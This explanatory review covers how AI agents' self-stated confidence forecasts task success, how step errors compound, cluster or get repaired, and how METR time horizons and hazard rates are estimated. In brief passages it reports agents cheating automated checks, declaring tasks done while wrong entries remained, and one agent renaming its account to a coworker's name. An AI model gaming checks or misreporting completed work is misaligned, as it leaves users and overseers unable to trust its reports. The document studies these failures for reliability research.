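# Predicting whether an AI agent will finish a long task from its own step-by-step confidence

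## What an agent's self-assessment is and how its forecasts are scored

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a task, chooses an action such as running a command or searching the web, reads the result and chooses again, until it stops. The AI company Anthropic gives a small example in the documentation for its agent software. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It opens the faulty file and the test file, edits the code and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the agent ends with a message saying that it has fixed the bug.

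Each of those actions, together with the reasoning before it, is a step. The whole attempt is a run, which papers also call a trajectory, rollout or episode. The run above took five steps and a closing message, but an agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it replies, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent.

In Bolin's account, the loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes to the user instead. This stopping rule doesn't check the work, so the edit to auth.ts could still be wrong in a way the three tests miss. Researchers therefore establish the outcome separately, for instance by comparing the agent's answer with a known correct answer, and record it as 1 for success or 0 for failure.

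The question is whether the agent's own estimates, collected during the run, predict its outcome. If they do, a user can stop a hopeless run before paying for the rest of it, or call in a person before the agent does something irreversible.

### Judging a step and forecasting the run

"Step-level self-assessment" can mean two different things. A step judgement estimates whether this particular action is right. A success forecast, made at the same moment, estimates whether the whole task will end in success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, writes the forecast as

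c_t ≈ P(Y = 1 | h_t)

where c_t is the confidence stated at step t, Y is the outcome of the run and h_t is everything in the agent's history up to that point.

An agent's confidence that its current step is correct can be much higher or lower than its forecast that the run will succeed. Suppose the agent has found that the bug is in a library it has no permission to change. Reading the library's documentation to confirm the cause is a sensible step that a fair judge would mark correct, but the run will still fail, so the success forecast should be near zero. Now suppose the agent edits the wrong function, reruns the tests, gets the same three failures, undoes the edit and finds the real fault. If the agent reliably reruns its tests and acts on the results, a success forecast of 90% would have been reasonable even when it made the wrong edit.

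An agent can take many correct steps in a run that fails and some wrong steps in a run that succeeds. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had human experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs. The experts gave a step +1 if it was correct and moved the task forward, or if it spotted and fixed an error. They gave 0 to neutral or exploratory steps and −1 to wrong or harmful ones. They also gave −1 to steps that depended on an earlier error, until the agent corrected the error or moved on to something unrelated. On BFCL, a test of multi-step tool use, 64.3% of the steps in failed runs were correct. On HotpotQA, where the agent must combine facts from several documents, 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong.

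Hathidara argues that the forecast is the only one of the two worth training, because a long task has many valid routes, which makes "correct step" ill-defined. That seems too strong, since two experts labelling independently agreed on 89.1% of the steps in Fan and colleagues' data, although they had official solutions and model-written annotations to help them. Step correctness is a usable notion, but it is different from what the forecast measures.

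The term "process reward model", meaning a model that scores the intermediate steps of a solution, is used both for models that judge the current step and for models that predict eventual success. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reserves the term for the first kind and calls the second a "value model". *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) does the same, and acknowledges the other usage in a footnote. *AgentPRM* (2025) uses the term for a model that estimates the chance of future success after a given action. Anyone reading a result about "step scores" therefore has to find out whether somebody marked the individual steps or the researchers labeled every step with the outcome of the run, as Hathidara does.

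Both kinds of estimate were studied earlier in plain question answering. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested two measures on Anthropic's models of the time. The first, P(True), is the probability a model gives to the option "True" when asked whether an answer it has just proposed is true. The second, P(IK), for "I know", is the probability a model gives, before proposing any answer, that it will get the question right. The researchers had to train the models to estimate P(IK). They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, and if 20 were right, the training data held 20 copies of that question labelled as known and 10 labelled as not known.

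The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave probabilities close to its actual accuracy on new trivia questions. On arithmetic, code and story completion, it could still partly distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, but its probabilities were often far off, mostly too low. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) later extended P(IK) to agents as P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", which the model estimates from the task description, part of a run or a finished piece of code.

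### Where the estimates come from

The method that takes the least computation, called verbal confidence, is to ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Hathidara's prompt has the agent write an action on one line and, on the next, a whole number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the episode will succeed. This adds only a few words per step, works with any model that returns text, and is available at every point of the run. Its weakness, as Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, is that no theory explains why the stated number should track anything.

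The wording of the confidence request also matters. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents give a score from 0 to 100 for each step of a web research task. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It scored its first four searches 70, 65, 60 and 55%, although the fourth produced the lead to the correct answer, Francis L. Bartels. After opening the page on Bartels, the agent gave scores of 85, 90 and 95%. Li and colleagues interpret the early scores as assessments of search directions that the agent later dropped. On that reading, the scores are closer to judgements of individual steps than to forecasts for the whole task.

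A token-probability signal can be computed without asking the agent a question. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each one. Averaging the negative logarithms of those probabilities over a step and taking the exponential gives the perplexity. If every token had probability 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and a higher value means the model was less certain of the text. Entropy, a related measure, is higher when the model spreads its probability more widely over the possible next tokens. Running the model already produces the probabilities behind both measures at every step. However, Oh and colleagues note that the makers of most leading models do not consistently provide access to them, and Li and colleagues had to restrict their study to models with downloadable weights for this reason. Both measures are also only indirectly related to whether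 the agent will finish its task. A model can split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" without being uncertain about the capital, and an agent with two equally good commands available will show high entropy even in a run that is going well.

Agreement between repeated runs is a third source of confidence. The researcher runs the agent several times on the same task and uses the share of runs that reach the same answer as the confidence. Li and colleagues used eight runs per task, which takes eight times the computation. The method also needs finished answers, so it cannot help in the middle of a run. One could resample only the next action, though the extra computation grows with every step and it is hard to decide when two actions agree. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two different database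 queries that return the same result, and of identical calls to an outside service that return different results because something changed in between.

Finally, a separate call to the same model can act as reviewer. Kaddour and colleagues gave a second copy of the coding agent's model read-only access to the project and asked it for a probability of success before the work began, after 25, 50 and 75% of the steps, and once the code was finished. A review of finished code took 12.7 steps on average and cost $0.23 per task. With a version of the prompt that told the reviewer to look for bugs, it took 23.4 steps and cost $0.52. A review costs much less than a failed deployment but much more than having the agent state a number in a tag, which matters most to anyone who wants an estimate at every step.

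### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose an agent makes ten runs and three succeed. The share of runs that succeed, here 30%, is the base rate, and no score for a forecast means much without it. Three forecasters give their estimates:

| Forecast | Discrimination (AUROC) | Calibration error (ECE) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every run | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 90% for the successes, 70% for the failures | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
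| 30% for every run | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Three successes and seven failures make 21 pairs. The forecaster that gives 80% to everything ties on all 21, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The forecaster that gives successes 90% and failures 70% orders every pair correctly, so its AUROC is 1. If it instead gave one success 70% and one failure 90%, its AUROC would fall to 16 out of 21, or 0.76.

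The AUROC uses only the order of the forecasts, so the perfect ranker would still score 1 if its forecasts had been 3% and 2%. Calibration is how well the forecasts match actual success rates, so about 70% of the runs given a 70% forecast should succeed. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups similar forecasts, takes the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For the perfect ranker, the gap is 0.1 on three runs and 0.7 on seven, which gives an ECE of 0.52. Its forecasts average 76% against a base rate of 30%, and a user who trusts them will let all ten runs go ahead.

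Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. If an agent's runs fail when it says 70%, anyone with a stock of past runs and their outcomes can learn this and relabel the forecast. Relabelling can't help a forecaster that always says 80% separate successes from failures, because every run would still get the same label. Kadavath and colleagues' results for arithmetic show the difference. A P(IK) model trained only on trivia already ranked arithmetic questions well, with an AUROC of 0.93. Training on arithmetic and other tasks too raised that to 0.99, while the Brier score, which also penalises bad calibration, fell from 0.194 to 0.042.

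The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so 0 is perfect and lower is better. It has a property that makes it popular for training: if the true chance of success is p and the forecast is c, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

which is smallest when c equals p. A forecaster does best by reporting the true chance and cannot gain by shading the number up or down. Lin and colleagues cite a decomposition from 1973 that splits the score into three parts: a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating likely successes from likely failures, plus a constant that depends only on the base rate. In the example the constant is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The perfect ranker earns a credit of 0.21 and pays a penalty of 0.346, and so finishes behind the forecaster that says 30% every time and separates nothing.

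A low Brier score can be almost worthless as evidence of forecasting skill. If the base rate is 3%, always forecasting 3% scores about 0.03. Kadavath and colleagues warn that questions the model got wrong and rated as unlikely to be right dominate their own score for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The fair comparison is with p(1 − p), the score from always forecasting the base rate p for the same agent and tasks. Brier scores from agents with different base rates are not directly comparable.

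ECE has a different problem because its value depends on how forecasts are grouped. Hathidara uses ten groups of equal width (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), while Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of forecasts. On the ten runs above, the second method would put one run in each group. The constant 30% forecast would then be off by 0.7 three times and by 0.3 seven times, for an ECE of 0.42 instead of 0. A real study would use more than ten runs, but studies of agents often have only about a hundred, so small differences in ECE between them deserve little weight.

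Forecasts made during a run can also score well without tracking how that run is going. Suppose the ten runs were five attempts at an easy task, three of them successful, and five at a task that the agent cannot do. A forecaster says 60% throughout every run of the easy task and 0% throughout every run of the other. Its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is 0.86. But it could have made the same forecasts before the first step, and they don't help identify which attempts at the easy task are going wrong. Hathidara separates three reasons why confidence may be higher in runs that succeed: the task is easy, this attempt is going well, or the run is near its end. Only the second is foresight about the run itself. To isolate it, Hathidara compares successes and failures of the same task at the same step number, which requires several runs per task and tasks that the agent completes only some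 of the time. Lin and colleagues similarly call for checking calibration separately at each step number, since overconfidence late in a run can otherwise cancel out underconfidence early on.

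## How errors in single steps turn into task failure

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right will still fail most long tasks if one mistake is enough to spoil them. The simplest model of this effect assumes that every step has the same probability p of being correct, whatever happened before it, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. A task of n steps then succeeds only if all n steps are correct, so the probability of success is

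p^n

At 99% per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this model to work out how long a task can get before the success rate drops to some level s. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms gives n × ln p = ln s, so the length is

H_s = ln s / ln p

| Step accuracy | Success on 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
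|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

If an agent has a fixed chance of error at each step, however small, its chance of completing the task falls towards zero as the task gets longer. Sinha and colleagues note that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, where he wrote on his slides that language models that write one token after another are "doomed".

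But under the same formula, small gains in step accuracy greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. When p is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Going from 99% to 99.5% looks minor on a benchmark of short questions, but it raises the 50% length from 69 steps to 138. Another quarter of a percentage point doubles it again. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that progress can appear to stall on short tasks while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing exponentially.

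The model also determines how a success forecast should change during a run. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the agent finds out immediately whether each step was right. After 50 correct steps, the forecast should have risen from 37% to 61%, because only 50 steps remain. At the first mistake, it should fall to zero. If the agent gets no feedback, its forecast should stay at 37% to the end, because finishing a step doesn't tell the agent whether it was right.

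### Does step accuracy stay constant?

To test the assumption of constant accuracy, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives a whole number between −99 and 99 for each of 100 common five-letter words. On every turn the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. They counted a turn as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

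The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, the share of runs without a mistake would not have fallen below half until turn 69. To fall below half by turn 15, a model must average less than about 95.5% per turn, and the measured accuracy of individual turns declined as the runs went on. The models stayed near-perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, but they made mistakes when they had to do both while keeping track of a total.

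Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because the model's own wrong answers pile up in it. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues filled the earlier turns with answers containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, so length alone does some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect. But as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, including for these very large models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to produce a likely continuation of the text so far, since another wrong answer is likely after a long list of them.

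The exceptions were the Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which had been trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This could be because the training rewards getting the task right over continuing the text, or because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Prompting the Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not have the same effect.

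The paper also reports results for other reasoning models, but these don't show whether the models have the same immunity. In this test, each model received all the words in a single message, so the conversation contained no earlier answers that could influence it. The researchers looked for the longest list that each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the p^n model, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 additions.

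Using a single p is also a problem because the parts of a step can fail at different rates. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, process 400 records one at a time. For each record, the model had to update a counter, do a small sum and say whether the record had appeared before. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps across 20 runs. Errors in the sums and copied codes stayed at around 0.4% per step. Errors in spotting repeats rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. Part of that rise came from harder questions, since a record can reappear after 300 steps only late in a run. When the gap between appearances was short, the model missed no more repeats late in a run than early. However, it wrongly called 39 new records repeats after step 200, compared with one before.

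Serval then changed the counter in the model's previous answer, adding 10 to the true value. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right value within two steps. The model's earlier perfect record on the counter was therefore little evidence that it could recover from errors, because it had not made any.

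### Voting on a million steps

One way to keep errors from compounding is to correct each step before taking the next. The most extreme demonstration uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would make its first mistake after about a thousand moves on average.

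Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the puzzle with gpt-4.1-mini, a relatively small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. They made a fresh call for every move, giving the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position. It saw none of the earlier history, so it could not condition on old mistakes.

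They also made several calls for each move and accepted an answer only once it had k more votes than any other. If a call gives the correct answer with probability p, and all wrong calls agree on the same rival answer, the correct one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.999, about the accuracy that Meyerson and colleagues measured for responses of normal length, requiring a lead of two votes lets through roughly one wrong move in a million. That would leave only a 35% chance of finishing this puzzle without an error. A lead of three, which they used, lets through one in a billion and raises the chance to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so making the puzzle much longer adds few votes per move.

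The method needs small steps for two reasons. The software can only count votes if separate calls produce matching answers, and voting picks out the correct answer only if that answer is more likely than any particular wrong one. If each call had to produce m moves, each correct with probability p, the chance of getting them all right would be p^m, and correct votes would become rare as m grew. In the researchers' cost model, at 99.9% accuracy per move, asking for 1,000 moves per call makes the whole solution nearly three times as expensive as asking for one, and asking for 10,000 makes it about 22,000 times as expensive. Voting is also harder to use for many steps in ordinary agent work, because good answers do not match. For example, ten competent repairs of the same function could be ten different pieces of code.

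Voting also depends on the calls making different mistakes. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two separate runs never went wrong on the same move. But during the full solution, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or broke the required format, because such responses tended to come from muddled reasoning. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

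In the running-sum test, by contrast, Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly. This is probably because all the votes on a turn came from calls that read the same long history and so shared any distortion it caused. The million-move result shows that a system can keep errors from compounding when someone supplies the plan, each step is tiny and the next call needs only the current position. An agent searching the web or repairing software rarely meets all three conditions.

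### Errors cluster in real runs

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by agents built on models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Most were software engineering tasks, where the agent fixes reported problems in real code, or "computer use" tasks, where it works in a command-line terminal. Human annotators marked a step as wrong only if it was a decision that changed something, was mistaken on the evidence available at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task.

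In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If errors were independent, the two figures in each pair would be equal.

Rahman and colleagues do not say whether these rates cover all their runs or only the runs that contained a mistake. Their counts of labels settle the matter fairly well. If w is the long-run share of wrong steps in software engineering, the two rates imply

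w = 0.030 × (1 − w) + 0.404 × w

which gives w = 4.8%. Across all 565 software runs, 737 of 17,117 steps were wrong, or 4.3%. Those 737 errors all fell in 259 runs, and within those runs alone the share would be around 10%. The same check for computer use gives 11.2% from the two rates and 10.9% from the counts for all runs. So the rates appear to include the runs in which nothing went wrong.

The simplest change to the p^n model that allows for this clustering is a two-state chain, in which the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was right. If the agent has a 3% chance of an error after a correct step, a 50-step software run has no errors with probability 0.97^50, or about 22%. If errors were independent with the same average rate of 4.8%, that probability would be 0.952^50, or about 9%. Both models produce the same number of errors on average, but the chain concentrates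 them in fewer runs, so more runs have none.

Errors bunch together even more in real runs than in the chain. The software runs averaged 30 steps and the computer-use runs 31. The table compares the share of runs with no wrong steps to the share each model predicts at that length.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
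| Average error rate implied | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Runs with no wrong step, if errors were independent | 23% | 2.5% |
| Runs with no wrong step, two-state chain | 40% | 18% |
| Runs with no wrong step, observed | 54% | 55% |

The comparison is rough, because the runs varied from a handful of steps to 200 and short runs are more likely to be clean. But run length can't fully explain the software results. In the part of the data that Rahman and colleagues released as a benchmark, clean software runs were longer on average than flawed ones (36 steps against 28). The chain also doesn't account for differences between runs. In the chain, one correct step returns any agent to the low error rate, however badly the run has gone so far. In practice, some tasks are hard for a given agent from start to finish and others are easy. If half of all runs had no chance of an error and the other half had a 10%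 chance at every step, the average error rate would be 5%, yet slightly more than half of 50-step runs would be clean.

For the same reason, only part of the jump from 3.0% to 40.4% is damage caused by the earlier mistake, as when an agent edits the wrong file and then builds on the edit. Another part comes from single misconceptions that annotators mark as wrong on several consecutive steps. The rest arises because agents make more mistakes on hard tasks, where the next step was likely to be wrong anyway. An AI judge that read the runs classed 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run as fresh and the others as consequences of earlier mistakes. In the last third, it classed only 39% as fresh. This suggests that real damage accumulates, although a second judge often disagreed about which mistakes were fresh.

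*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a review of 1,547 papers on long tasks, also describes outcomes that split into runs that go fine and runs that derail completely. Its clearest case is Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it falls into a loop of confusion and rarely recovers. These collapses show no clear relation to how full the model's context is, so running out of context space does not seem to explain them.

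### How often agents recover

The p^n model also assumes that a mistake is final. Suppose instead that the agent repairs each mistake with probability r. The chance that a step does lasting damage is then (1 − p)(1 − r), and the probability of success becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n

With 99% step accuracy, repairing 19% of mistakes stretches the 50% length from 69 steps to 85. Repairing 75% would stretch it to 277.

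The 19% comes from *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026), which tested Qwen3-8B on two multi-turn tool-use benchmarks before training it to recover better. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, marked every explicit error and decided whether the agent later corrected it. On BFCL, 79% of runs contained an error, and on τ²-bench, which includes conversations with a simulated user, 96% did. The agent repaired 19.2% of its wrong steps on BFCL and 17.5% on τ²-bench. It repaired all of its errors in 18% of the flawed BFCL runs, but in only 3% of the flawed τ²-bench runs, where nearly three steps in ten were wrong.

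Qwen3-8B is a small model, and stronger ones can do much better where the environment helps them. Rahman and colleagues counted a run as recovered if the agent solved the task despite having made a mistake. Agents recovered in 30.5% of flawed runs overall, 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback, because tests can expose a bad edit and confirm its repair, whereas a terminal task often provides neither kind of feedback. That is plausible, but the computer-use tasks were also harder for these agents. Judging by the paper's figures, agents solved about half of the computer-use tasks in which they made no marked mistake, compared with about 77% of such software tasks.

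In the software runs, agents solved about 77% of tasks when annotators marked no step as wrong and 72% when they marked at least one, so knowing whether a run contained a marked error would have helped very little in predicting the result. Half of the failed software runs had no marked error. Rahman and colleagues describe such failures as diffuse, meaning that they result from several weak decisions rather than a single clear error.

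Noticing a mistake did not help much either. The AI judges recorded whether the agent's later reasoning acknowledged the first mistake. In software engineering, agents solved the task 76% of the time whether or not they had acknowledged the mistake. In computer use, the rates were 18% with an acknowledgement and 16% without. An agent may see that a command failed but not know what to do instead.

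Newer models also struggle with errors they inherit. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, used a benchmark in which an agent fills a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by querying tools for the correct entries. They took 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value, froze them two-thirds of the way through and had gpt-5.5 or claude-sonnet-5 continue. They then checked up to three of the entries that had been missing or wrong when each run was frozen, and found that the new agents got 50% of them right. These entries included ordinary unfinished work, and most continuations used up their limit of 24 steps, so the 50% doesn't measure only how well the agents repair errors. The study also didn't compare these runs with runs that had no error.

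Agents' accuracy also depended on how the mistake was presented to them. When Pakhomov and colleagues added a note that identified the wrong action and gave the correct value, agents got 66% of the entries right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show the earlier agent entering the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one, agents got 44% right. This suggests a limit to the remedy Sinha and colleagues used in the running-sum test, where removing old turns from the model's view improved accuracy. The wrong total in that test existed only in the conversation, whereas a wrong database entry remains after someone deletes every mention of it, and the agent is then less likely to find it.

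The agent often does not check what it has entered. The 319 cases came from 1,350 runs, and the agent declared the task done in 1,074 of them. In 393 of those 1,074 runs (37%), the grid still contained a wrong value that the agent had entered and the software had confirmed. The confirmation meant only that the software had stored the value as instructed.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents and looked for the origin of the error in each. The typical fault appeared 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, the agents received evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The researchers report that no response in any of the runs removed the faulty state. However, they studied only failures,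 and a run in which an agent fixed the problem would probably have succeeded and so been left out of the sample.

### When independence is a good enough approximation

Chen and colleagues call independent compounding a useful null model, not a confirmed law, which seems right. It works best when steps are uniform and each one starts from a clean, correct description of the situation. The Towers of Hanoi calls came close to meeting these conditions, and the formula was a reliable guide to how many votes the puzzle would need. The model also gives a reasonable explanation of why a small drop in error rate matters more on long tasks than on short ones.

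An ordinary agent's chance of success is poorly predicted by p^n, its average step accuracy p raised to the number of steps n. For the computer-use runs, p^n predicts that one run in forty would be free of mistakes, but more than half were. Allowing for errors that follow one another improves the prediction, but it is still far off, and a run with no marked mistakes can still fail. Success is more likely than p^n suggests when errors cluster or the agent repairs them, and less likely than the early steps suggest when accuracy declines during the run.

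Such a decline can have causes other than self-conditioning. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) found that in long data-analysis sessions, agents took on average 4.3 fewer steps per user request late in the session than early on. They relied more on results they had already computed and checked less, which may make an early error harder to find. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), a study of more than 3,100 runs, found that the mix of failures also shifts as tasks get longer, with planning errors and forgotten information becoming the main obstacles. A p measured on short tasks may therefore reflect different weaknesses from those that end long runs.

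The number of steps, n, can itself depend on whether the agent fails. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run was long because it had gone wrong. Fitting p^n to observed run lengths therefore treats some effects of failure as causes. Measuring length by how long the task takes a person avoids this problem, and success rates on that scale can also show whether the risk of failure stays constant or falls as tasks get longer.

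Errors cluster, which helps forecasting in one way. Early signs of trouble in a run help predict how later steps will go, and an agent that could recognise those signs could base its confidence on them. If every step carried the same independent risk, two runs of the same length with no known mistakes would always deserve the same forecast, however the agent behaved.

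## What success rates by task length reveal about failure rates

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of how agents do on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long the tasks take humans. It uses these to estimate each model's time horizon, the task length at which it expects the agent to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Other researchers have used the same data to study whether an agent's risk of failing, per minute of task, stays constant or falls as the task goes on. This matters for any forecast made during a run because, if the risk falls, an agent that gets halfway without a mistake should be much more confident about the second half than it was about the first.

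### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first determines how long each task takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, to attempt the task as quickly as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable attempts, it uses experts' estimates or the times its testers needed.

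The agent then makes six independent runs at each task. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed the check by cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which has a smooth S-shape, to the results. The curve predicts success from the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts for as much as going from ten to twenty. If t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is

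1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls with length. At t = h the formula gives 50% for any β. Setting it equal to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/β). When Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's public data, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 241 minutes and a β of about 0.8. Its 80% horizon is then 42 minutes.

The four hours in a four-hour horizon are the time a human expert needs for the task. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and often write in one go what a person would write in several attempts. The horizontal axis and any hazard rate "per minute" therefore refer to minutes of a human expert's work, not to the agent's time or number of steps.

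METR's newest figures date from November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months across METR's old and new task suites, a pace of tenfold growth a year. When METR (2026) released an enlarged suite in January, it reported that the horizon had doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or a little over threefold growth a year.

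The trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the task suite had few very long tasks and the model solved many of them. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time. A March research note (METR, 2026) reports that results had also become more sensitive to analysis choices. For example, correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

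Uncertainty in the human times has a similar effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

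The tasks also have clear instructions and results that software can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the November update added more open-ended work, and the models did worse on it. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

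### Constant and falling hazard rates

A hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's results fitted a constant hazard rate per human minute quite well. The chance of success would then be

0.5^(t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. Ord called T a half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete half of all two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. This is the p^n model with human minutes in place of steps.

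In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use when the risk of death or breakdown changes with age. It adds one parameter, k:

0.5^((t/T)^k)

The hazard rate is proportional to t^(k−1). If k is 1, the rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the rate rises over time, as it does for a machine that wears out. If k is below 1, the rate falls. With k = 0.6, the rate 100 minutes into a task is 40% of the rate at 10 minutes.

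Hamilton found k below 1 for every model and for the human professionals. Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 that this had changed his mind. He was persuaded because k was statistically significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He says the models' values cluster around 0.6, with little change as models improved over the years, and gives 0.37 for humans. The table shows what these values imply.

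| Length of task | Success if k = 1 | Success if k = 0.6 | Success if k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For the same 50% horizon, a lower k means more successes on very long tasks but more failures on short ones.

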